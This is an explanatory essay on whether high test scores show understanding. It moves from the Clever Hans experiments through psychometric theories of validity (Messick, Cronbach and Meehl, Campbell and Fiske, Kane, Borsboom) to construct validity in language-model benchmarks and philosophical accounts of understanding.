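# Do High Test Scores Show Understanding? Construct Validity, Guessing and Gaming

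## What test scores are taken to show

A test is a set of tasks that samples what somebody can do, with a rule for turning the results into a score. Schools, employers and licensing boards use scores to judge things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a student understands mechanics, and researchers now judge AI systems similarly. Psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological measurement, covers when such judgments are sound. A high score can have causes other than understanding. A well-documented early case involved a horse in Berlin.

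### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten exhibited his horse Hans every day in a courtyard in north Berlin. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and seemed to know the calendar. Experienced educators put him at about the stage of a child of 13 or 14. Trickery looked unlikely, since von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away. That September, a commission whose members included a circus manager found no sign of intentional help.

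The psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated further between 13 October and 29 November of that year, and left his co-worker Oskar Pfungst to run the experiments. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes asking the same kind of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present knew it. For the second condition, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. With sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

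| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody present knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct (49 trials) |
| Pointing out written words | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Because Pfungst alternated the two conditions, tiredness or a bad mood could not easily explain the failures. A defender could still argue that Hans sensed when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. In the next experiment, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and asked for numbers that he himself knew. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see Pfungst (6%). In 56 trials in which he wore the same blinders but could see the questioner, 89% of his answers were right. Neither the questioner's ignorance nor the discomfort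 of the blinders can explain that difference.

In an earlier round with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those trials right, against 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing, which makes roughly 34 correct answers out of 64 and gives the impression that the horse could answer without seeing anybody.

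Hans was watching for movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst timed the two movements with stopwatches, but the results were untidy for von Osten, whose movements were the hardest to see. Pfungst got stronger proof by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head a little, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

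Pfungst then played the horse's role himself in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of head movement, usually of less than a millimetre and almost always without knowing it.

### Item, score, construct

In testing terms, each question put to Hans was an *item*, and his *score* was the share of items he got right. The *construct* is the attribute a test's makers want to measure, here the ability to do arithmetic. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from taps, pencil marks or text on a screen.

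That inference runs from *performance*, what the test-taker did on this occasion, to *competence*, what the test-taker is able to do. Hans's performance was excellent, but Pfungst found no arithmetical competence behind it. When Pfungst was the questioner, Hans gave the number 7 correctly in 53% of the first half of the trials and 96% of the second half. Pfungst attributed the gain to his own practice as a questioner.

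Performance can also fall short of competence, as when a child who can subtract misreads the question. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) credits Firestone with bringing this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. Firestone argued that differences in how experimenters give a task to each can distort the result. Hu and Frank, also cited there, showed that extra demands in a task can hide what an AI model is able to do. The point is fair, but anyone can use it to explain away any failure. Von Osten explained away Hans's failures in the blinder trials and the trials in which nobody knew the answer, partly by appealing to emotions he imagined in the horse. A claim of hidden competence deserves attention when its defender names the obstacle, so that somebody can remove it and test again.

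### Reliability and validity

Hans got about 90% of his answers right throughout Pfungst's experiments when von Osten asked the questions. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, explains *reliability* as consistency over repeated applications of a measurement procedure. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. Theorists disagree about the foundations of validity, but on any ordinary account, Hans's score was reliable without being a valid measure of arithmetic.

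A little algebra shows how the two come apart. Classical test theory, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues set it out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*, with reliability = var(*T*) / var(*X*)

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely scores differ among test-takers. The name "true score" misleads many readers. *T* is only the average that a test-taker would get over endless equivalent versions of the same test, and anything that affects the score steadily becomes part of it. Suppose that *T* consists of a part *C* that comes from the construct and a part *S* that comes from some steady irrelevant source, and that the two are uncorrelated. Then:

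reliability = [var(*C*) + var(*S*)] / [var(*C*) + var(*S*) + var(*E*)]

If var(*C*) is 10, var(*S*) is 80 and var(*E*) is 10, reliability is 0.9. Most testers would be pleased with that, although the construct accounts for only a tenth of the variance in scores. Low reliability limits validity, since a score made mostly of random error cannot measure anything well, but high reliability does not guarantee validity.

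Reliability also depends on what counts as repeating the test. About forty people got some response from the horse Hans, but at first he answered reliably only for von Osten and for Schillings, a zoologist who had befriended him. An examiner who picked questioners at random from the Berlin public would have found his answers unreliable.

Strictly, the error was in how people interpreted the score. Messick's (1995) central claim in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* is that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself. Hans's taps were fairly good evidence of how well a horse detects tiny movements, and Pfungst concluded that Hans was far better at this than the average person.

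### Two threats to validity

Messick divides the ways a test can fail into two kinds. The first is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the test leaves out part of what the construct includes. A driving exam held entirely on paper can show that a candidate knows the rules of the road, but it does not test braking, steering or judging a gap in traffic, so a pass is poor evidence that the candidate can drive.

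The second threat is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct. A history test written in needlessly difficult prose is partly a reading test, and a weak reader who knows the history will score too low. Messick holds that every assessment has both threats to some degree. He also warns that what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics to others is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

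The history test is an example of irrelevant *difficulty*. Messick's other category is irrelevant *easiness*, where something outside the construct helps people reach the right answer. His examples include a reading passage that some candidates already know well, and a sight-reading examination piece that a musician has already practised. Hans had the same sort of advantage on nearly every item. Irrelevant difficulty is a serious fairness problem because it makes capable people look incapable. But the main reasons to doubt that a *high* score shows understanding are irrelevant easiness and whatever the test left out.

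### Language models and benchmarks

A *language model* is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The usual score is the proportion of items answered correctly, so a model that gets 150 out of 200 right scores 75%. For multiple-choice items, a program checks each answer against a key. Free-text answers can be worded in different ways, so evaluators need a way to judge whether each one is correct, and they often use another language model to do this.

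That single percentage can measure more than one thing. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the American standards agency NIST separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on these particular items, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the benchmark's items are only a sample. NIST analyzed 22 models and found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same average can also come from different patterns of answers. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but when asked the same question repeatedly, they answered more consistently on the table problems.

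Neither kind of accuracy is the construct. Hans would have had high generalized accuracy, since he could usually answer new sums as long as the questioner knew the total. Stumpf reports that von Osten took this success on new problems as proof that the horse had grasped the meaning of number. Asking more questions from the same pool, under the same conditions, would have strengthened von Osten's conviction without showing that Hans depended on the questioner.

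Inferring an ability from accuracy on a test requires its own evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, treats this inference as a weak point of current practice. It notes that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when the tasks are poorly linked to the ability. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

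### Guessing and gaming

*Guessing* means answering without the knowledge the item requires and leaving the result to chance. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right one time in four on average. Hans similarly tended to tap 3 whatever the question. About a sixth of the wrong answers he gave Pfungst were 3s, so Pfungst gave him little credit when 3 happened to be right.

*Gaming* means deliberately raising a score without raising the competence. A candidate can do it by memorising a stolen answer key, and so can a school, or a company that wants its model to look capable. Peh and colleagues list cheating and test-wiseness (skill at exploiting the form of a test) as classic sources of irrelevant easiness. They add a recent source, found in tests of how well people work with AI, where a candidate can paste in the task and submit the AI's reply.

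Guessing and gaming can overlap, as when a candidate with a minute left fills in every blank because there is no penalty for wrong answers. But they affect scores differently. Luck varies from one attempt to the next, so guessing adds random error and lowers reliability, though over many items it adds a fairly predictable number of marks. A stolen answer key works every time, so it can raise a score to 100% and may make the test look more reliable.

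Hans's use of the head movement was a *shortcut*, a way of getting items right without the competence they are supposed to test. It was neither guessing nor gaming. He had picked it up over four years of lessons rewarded with carrots, and nobody had intended him to. A language model can acquire shortcuts from its training data in a similar way. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but an unintended shortcut undermines the inference from score to competence as much as a deliberate one. Stumpf thought von Osten was probably not a fraud, and he placed that judgment at the end of the investigation because the findings about the horse did not depend on it.

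## What makes a test a valid measure

Hans did well at adding, counting, reading number cards and pointing out words. A child who could do all four would have convinced most people of their ability, because consistent results across several tasks are usually good evidence of one. Theorists of testing disagree about what the evidence for a test has to show. In the three main accounts, validity depends on how a score relates to other measurements, on the argument from the score to a conclusion, or on what causes scores to differ.

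### A place in a network of laws

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome people already accept as what they want to predict. An employer can give applicants a block-handling test and later compare their scores with their output at work. Nobody has an equally accepted criterion for anxiety, intelligence or understanding of mechanics. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychiatrist who rates an otherwise easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A tester who used that rating as the criterion would be checking one doubtful measure against another.

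"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed defining a construct by the laws in which it occurs. An interlocking system of such laws is called a *nomological network*. Some laws connect constructs to each other, and some connect a construct to things people can observe. The laws can be statistical, meaning they hold only on average, but at least some must involve observations.

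Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failing. In further imaginary findings, the scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The whole pattern fits a measure of anxiety but not one of ambition.

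The best argument for this account is that it explains how a measure can become better than the judgments it started from. People first judged temperature by touch. They found that a column of mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that different observers' readings agreed well, and that a substance's melting point hardly varied when measured this way. Physicists eventually explained the expansion with a theory of moving particles. By then nobody would have rejected a thermometer reading because it differed from how hot something felt.

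Researchers can also use a network to estimate validity roughly. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance, but even the lower figure could be too high, because the test and the laboratory problem may share variance unrelated to creativity.

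The main objection is that psychology has few laws precise enough to define anything. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that while researchers are still discovering the laws, "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is". They also saw that data cannot settle some disputes between people with different networks. If one researcher means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can validate a test for one of them and discredit it for the other. Many psychologists have not tried to build a network. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* says that few have followed the advice to quantify validity in this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends abandoning the networks and judging scientific theories by how well they explain things.

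### Separating the construct from the format

A more practical problem with correlations is that two tests can agree because they share a format. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait (a construct) and a method of measuring it. Sharing either one can make scores correlate. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in a table.

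The table gives two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct, and *discriminant* evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of different constructs. For example, if a test of social skill ranks people exactly as a vocabulary test does, it probably measures vocabulary instead.

An invented example shows how badly things can go. A school examines its students in mechanics and in history, using a multiple-choice paper and an oral examination for each. Suppose that knowledge of mechanics and knowledge of history are unrelated. Suppose also that each format rewards a skill of its own, such as a knack for eliminating options or an easy manner with examiners, and that these skills are unrelated to each other and to both subjects. If scores, knowledge and skill all have a variance of 1, let

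score = 0.4 × knowledge of the subject + 0.8 × skill at the format + error

The subject has a weight of 0.4 and the format a weight of 0.8. Squaring these weights gives their shares of the variance, which are 16% for the subject and 64% for the format. Error accounts for the other 20%. The correlation between two scores is the product of their weights on whatever they share. Two mechanics scores in different formats share only the subject, so they correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two multiple-choice scores in different subjects share only the format, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

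| | Mechanics, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Mechanics, oral | History, oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.64 | (0.80) | | |
| Mechanics, oral | 0.16 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| History, oral | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 | (0.80) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and they look acceptable. A student's score on the multiple-choice mechanics paper predicts the same student's score on the multiple-choice history paper much better than it predicts the result of the oral examination in mechanics. A teacher who had only the multiple-choice papers might think students did well in both subjects because of general academic ability, but the oral results count against that explanation.

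Campbell and Fiske require measures of the same construct by different methods to correlate substantially, and more highly than measures that share neither construct nor method. The invented examinations barely meet this requirement, with correlations of 0.16 against 0.00. Measures of the same construct by different methods should also correlate more highly than measures of different constructs by the same method, and the examinations do not meet this requirement, with 0.16 against 0.64. The constructs must also relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three constructs to check. If the weights were reversed, to 0.8 for the subject and 0.4 for the format, 0.64 and 0.16 would swap places in the table. The reliabilities would still be 0.80, so the school cannot tell from them whether its examinations mainly measure the subject or the format.

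In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive", and a word-association test was meant to measure the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, almost as high as the ratings' own reliabilities. No correlation between the ratings and the word-association test exceeded 0.16, even for the same trait. The ratings may have reflected little more than how much the children liked each other.

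In R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study, a social intelligence test failed to show discriminant validity. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. On the whole, they correlated at least as well with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

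The comparison works only if the methods really differ. Two written tests with different layouts both depend on reading speed, which raises all the correlations between them. Even a new scoring rule for the same items can count as a different method if it ranks people differently. Hans's four tasks looked varied, but he succeeded at them only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

### An argument from score to use

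Messick held that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned a similar view into a procedure. Testers write down what they intend to claim or do based on a score, along with the assumptions behind each step of their reasoning. They then examine whether those assumptions are plausible.

The same test score can support one claim and not another. A school readiness test may predict quite well which five-year-olds will struggle in kindergarten. But a school that uses it to keep low scorers back for a year needs evidence that waiting helps those children do better than they otherwise would have. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* reports that the 2014 standards of three American professional bodies give central importance to both the interpretation and the use of scores,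 but that some specialists doubt whether practice has followed.

Kane's chain of inference has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. It can be applied, for example, to the claim that 85% on a school physics test shows understanding of mechanics.

Scoring turns the student's answers into the figure of 85%. It assumes that the marking credits only good answers. This assumption fails if the answer key contains a mistake or an examiner is generous to neat handwriting. As evidence for this assumption, *Validation of educational assessments* lists trials of the wording and the answer options, and the selection and training of markers.

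Generalisation is the inference from a score of 85% on these items to a score of about 85% on all the tasks that the syllabus allows. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that Kane calls this larger set the "universe of generalisation". The inference assumes that the items are a fair sample and that there are enough of them. If the test has 40 items drawn at random, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40), or about 5.6 percentage points, so the student's score over the whole syllabus could easily be from 74% to 96%. If 35 of the 40 items are about falling bodies, that calculation no longer applies, and the uncertainty is probably greater.

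Extrapolation is the inference from how a student does on the syllabus to how they would handle mechanics elsewhere, for instance in judging whether a ladder will slip. It assumes that what earns marks in an examination also works outside it. A student who has learned which formula goes with which kind of diagram may score 85% on every syllabus paper and still be unable to judge whether the ladder will slip. Claims about "understanding" depend mostly on this inference, and a school that checks only its marking and its sampling has not examined it.

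The decision link leads from understanding to an action, such as letting the student skip an introductory course. The assumption is that students above the chosen mark do at least as well without the course as with it. The claim about mechanics does not strictly include this link, but schools usually intend to act on the marks they collect.

The decision to let the student skip the course depends on all four assumptions. If the school is 90% sure of each, and the assumptions are independent, it should be only about 66% sure that they all hold.

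Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that current validity theory uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the score, and how well it supports a use. If a physics test measures mechanics accurately but a school uses the results foolishly, it seems odd to call the test less valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises an objection that matters more for the physics test. The chain shows the school what to check but does not define understanding of mechanics. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network like Cronbach and Meehl's.

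### A cause of the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. They conclude that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's relations with other attributes.

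This definition rules out measures that only correlate with an attribute. In some schools, students who understand mechanics may also keep tidy notebooks. Marks for tidiness would then correlate with understanding, and might even fit a network, but nobody would call them a measure of it. Pfungst's experiments were causal in the same sense. He found out what produced the horse's taps by blocking its view and moving his own head, and he could not have learned this from more correct sums.

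A test can fail the causal condition even when the attribute clearly exists. *When is a Measure of Oxytocin No Such Thing?* (McCullough, 2017) gives the example of laboratory tests for the hormone oxytocin. If a chemist adds oxytocin to a sample, a valid test should let them calculate the amount added from the change in the reading. McCullough argues that this is impossible with some of the most popular tests, and that their readings might be no better than random numbers.

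Oxytocin is an easy case because nobody doubts that it exists. Philosophers and psychologists still argue about whether constructs such as reasoning ability are real or convenient summaries, and critics object that the definition requires something testers can seldom establish. A defender can answer that a definition need not explain how to check whether a test meets it, and that the difficulty of finding a cause doesn't justify settling for a correlation. This is a fair defense of the definition, but a school that wants to validate a physics test still needs evidence.

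In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that standard measurement models support causal claims about differences between people, but not about what happens within one person. Differences in understanding may therefore explain why one student outscores another without explaining how either student reached an answer. To learn that, a researcher has to model the individual's thinking directly.

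### What benchmark makers report

Most makers of AI benchmarks have not got as far as choosing between these accounts. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search narrowed the initial 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 specialists selected the final 445. They recorded what ability each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence its makers gave.

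Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the ability, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none, which leaves many AI researchers in the position of the two psychologists arguing about aggressiveness. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a remedy from Wallach and colleagues, in which researchers collect the things people mean by a term such as "mathematical ability" and choose one definition to suit their purpose before building the test.

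The other percentages show where Kane's links are weak:

- **Scoring.** Exact matching against a key played some part in 81.3% of the benchmarks. About a fifth (21.1%) asked for at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data, so a model could lose marks for its formatting.
- **Generalisation.** The makers of 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Convenient items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. An examination that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict performance on larger numbers.
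- **Extrapolation.** Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, which is where convergent evidence would come from.

The reviewers found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, counting even an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes slightly further than the percentages support, since a benchmark can be valid without anyone having shown it. The reviewers use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as their worked example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

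The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and most articles had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Estimating capabilities from many benchmarks

Convergent and discriminant evidence requires scores from many models on many tasks, and the models have to differ. Such differences are becoming harder to find among the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the best models' scores were tightly bunched on 29. Bunched scores tend to correlate weakly regardless of what the benchmarks measure.

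Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, avoided the problem by using 4,395 models of all sizes from a public leaderboard. He took their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice collection in this version, and fitted a *factor model*:

**x** = **Lf** + **e**

Here **x** lists a model's scores on the tasks, **f** lists its levels on a smaller number of underlying capabilities, and **e** is the error specific to each task. The table **L** contains the *loadings*, the weights connecting capabilities to tasks. The invented school examinations are a small example, with loadings of 0.4 and 0.8 set by hand. Kearns had to estimate the loadings from the scores. Tasks meant to measure the same capability should load heavily on the same factor (convergent evidence), and tasks meant to measure other capabilities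 should load less on that factor (discriminant evidence).

Kearns's ordinary factor model did not separate the tasks well, because a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance they shared. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in earlier data from the same leaderboard and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it mostly reflects model size, the number of adjustable values in the network. He therefore built a *structured capabilities model*, which lets size influence the capabilities and replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing floor. In this model, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on sarcasm and causal judgment, and the third on following objects through many steps.

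These groups make sense, but the evidence that size had been mistaken for a capability is weaker than Kearns suggests. When he used the S-shaped curve and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from controlling for size. Controlling for size also lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

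A correlation between scores and model size doesn't by itself make a test invalid, since larger models may be more capable. Cronbach and Meehl similarly expected items on an intelligence test to correlate with children's age, and would distrust one only if the correlation reached something like 0.95 within an elementary school. Model size explained 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.69.

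Kearns also held back each task in turn and predicted the scores of the top fifth of models on it. His model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks than a rival method that does not account for measurement error. Its average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the rival, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns makes no causal claim and notes that multiple-choice tasks may not represent other formats. Campbell and Fiske would have gone further, since a researcher with only one method cannot tell how much of any factor is due to the format.

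### Networks and mechanisms in language models

Kearns warns that researchers cannot apply whole theories of human ability to language models without distorting them. Freiesleben still recommends starting from such a theory. People who hear that a model can reason expect the same of it as of a person who can reason, so he wants the technical meaning to stay close to the human one. His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels, from narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, through broad capabilities such as reasoning, to a general factor.

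Before building any benchmark, researchers would write down how reasoning should relate to its tasks and to other capabilities. In Freiesleben's illustration, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. They would then build a benchmark for each task, check that its items represent the task and that other benchmarks for the same task give similar results, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then compare the correlations across many models with the ones they expected. A mismatch may mean that a benchmark is bad or that the theory is wrong for language models, and no rule determines which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because the field has little experience validating benchmarks.

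He argues that the network account gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring anyone to show that a thing called reasoning exists inside a model. The account may also suit AI better than psychology, because few people will sit dozens of tests, whereas a researcher can easily run the same model on dozens of benchmarks. However, Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac made an early attempt to sort leaderboard tasks by Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories and could not get an acceptable fit. Nobody had built those tasks around the theory, so the failure does not show whether the tasks or the theory were at fault.

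Defenders of Kane's approach can easily reply by putting the network inside the argument as a premise. Kane allowed for this, and some recent frameworks for AI evaluation do it. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can complement each other, and he expects the argument-based approach to matter more when attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. He and Kane's defenders disagree largely about what to work on first.

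The causal account is harder to reconcile with his view. Its defenders could refuse to speak of measuring capabilities in language models until someone shows that the capabilities exist, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive because such language helps people describe and predict what models do. The defenders could instead say that a capability is just the behaviour. But success on one set of tasks does not cause success on another, so this would leave only a pattern of associations, as in the network account.

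The more interesting reply is based on *mechanistic interpretability*, research that looks for the internal parts of a model that produce particular behaviour. If researchers found parts that reliably caused correct answers across many kinds of reasoning task, they would have good evidence for both of Borsboom's conditions. Freiesleben answers that the mechanisms found so far are mostly narrow, such as those for facts about places like Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and that nobody has a robust mapping for anything as complex as reasoning.

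He also points out that if a causal structure exists, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them is necessary. It is not sufficient, because a shared format can also produce high correlations, as the school examinations show. Work on mechanisms could help well before anyone locates reasoning in a model, because to show that a benchmark score is invalid, a researcher only has to find that something else is producing the right answers. Pfungst showed that head movements were controlling the horse's taps without needing a theory of how a horse might do arithmetic.

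## What a test of understanding has to measure

Whichever account of validity a school prefers, it has to decide what it means to understand mechanics before it can check whether a test measures that understanding. It also has to defend the inference from test scores to understanding, which people seldom spell out when they make it about a student or a language model.

### The argument from a high score

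The inference has two premises:

1. People who understand mechanics do well on this test.
2. People who do not understand mechanics would not do this well on it.

A student scores 85%, so the student understands mechanics.

The first premise is easier to believe than the second, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Measles causes a fever, but most people with a fever do not have measles. The first premise supports a different inference, from a low score to a lack of understanding. The conclusion follows from the second premise and the score, without the first premise.

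In practice both premises hold only roughly. Suppose half of a class understands mechanics, and 95% of those students pass the test, compared with 5% of the rest. Then 95% of the students who pass understand mechanics. If only 70% of the students who understand mechanics pass, that figure falls only to 93%. But if instead half of the students who don't understand mechanics pass, it falls to 66%. A tester who wants to trust high scores should therefore find out how well people can do on the test without understanding the subject.

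Whether a high score shows understanding depends on who takes the test. A pocket calculator would get full marks in long division, but nobody would conclude that it understands division. The educators who put the horse Hans at the stage of a child of 13 or 14 assumed that his correct answers required arithmetic. They were right that a child would have needed arithmetic to give those answers, but Hans had another way of getting them.

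### What understanding adds to knowing facts

A student who has heard from a teacher that a ladder slipped because the floor was wet knows why it slipped, but may have no idea whether it would have stayed up at a steeper angle. Hills (2016) uses cases like this in *Understanding Why* to distinguish knowing why something is so from understanding why. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and work out the conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same for similar cases that nobody has explained to them.

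Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, puts more emphasis on dependence. In his view, understanding why the ladder slips means grasping how the slipping depends on the floor, the angle and the load, and so being able to answer "what if" questions about them. Grimm counts this grasp as a kind of knowledge, while Hills thinks a person can know why the ladder slips without it. The dispute matters little to an examiner, because both would want the student to handle a changed case.

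Elgin (2017), in *True Enough*, argues that we understand whole topics rather than single facts, that understanding comes in degrees, and that it can make use of falsehoods. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that do not attract one another, although real molecules have size and do attract one another. A student who can reason from this model may understand gases better than one who can recite twenty true statements about them.

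On these accounts, a test that asks only for facts underrepresents the construct. It should also ask for explanations, applications to new cases and answers to "what if" questions. An explanation alone is weak evidence, since a student can memorise it. The cases must be new to the test-taker, not just to the examiner, which is hard to ensure when the test-taker is a language model that has read far more than any examiner.

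Some benchmark makers try to test more than recall. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati et al., 2026) divides 2,228 items almost equally among recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning. Despite the title, Schroeder and colleagues argue that scores on the benchmark reflect performance rather than underlying competence.

### A machine that looks up every reply

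Even a test that covers all of these abilities records only answers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that a machine could pass without any intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason.

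Block asks the reader to imagine programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types out the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine gives a sensible reply to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

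Block compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once people learn this, they stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence, although the moves have not changed. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, which is close to Borsboom's causal condition for a valid test.

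An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. His answer works against the definition, but a teacher needs the second premise to be true only of test-takers who could exist.

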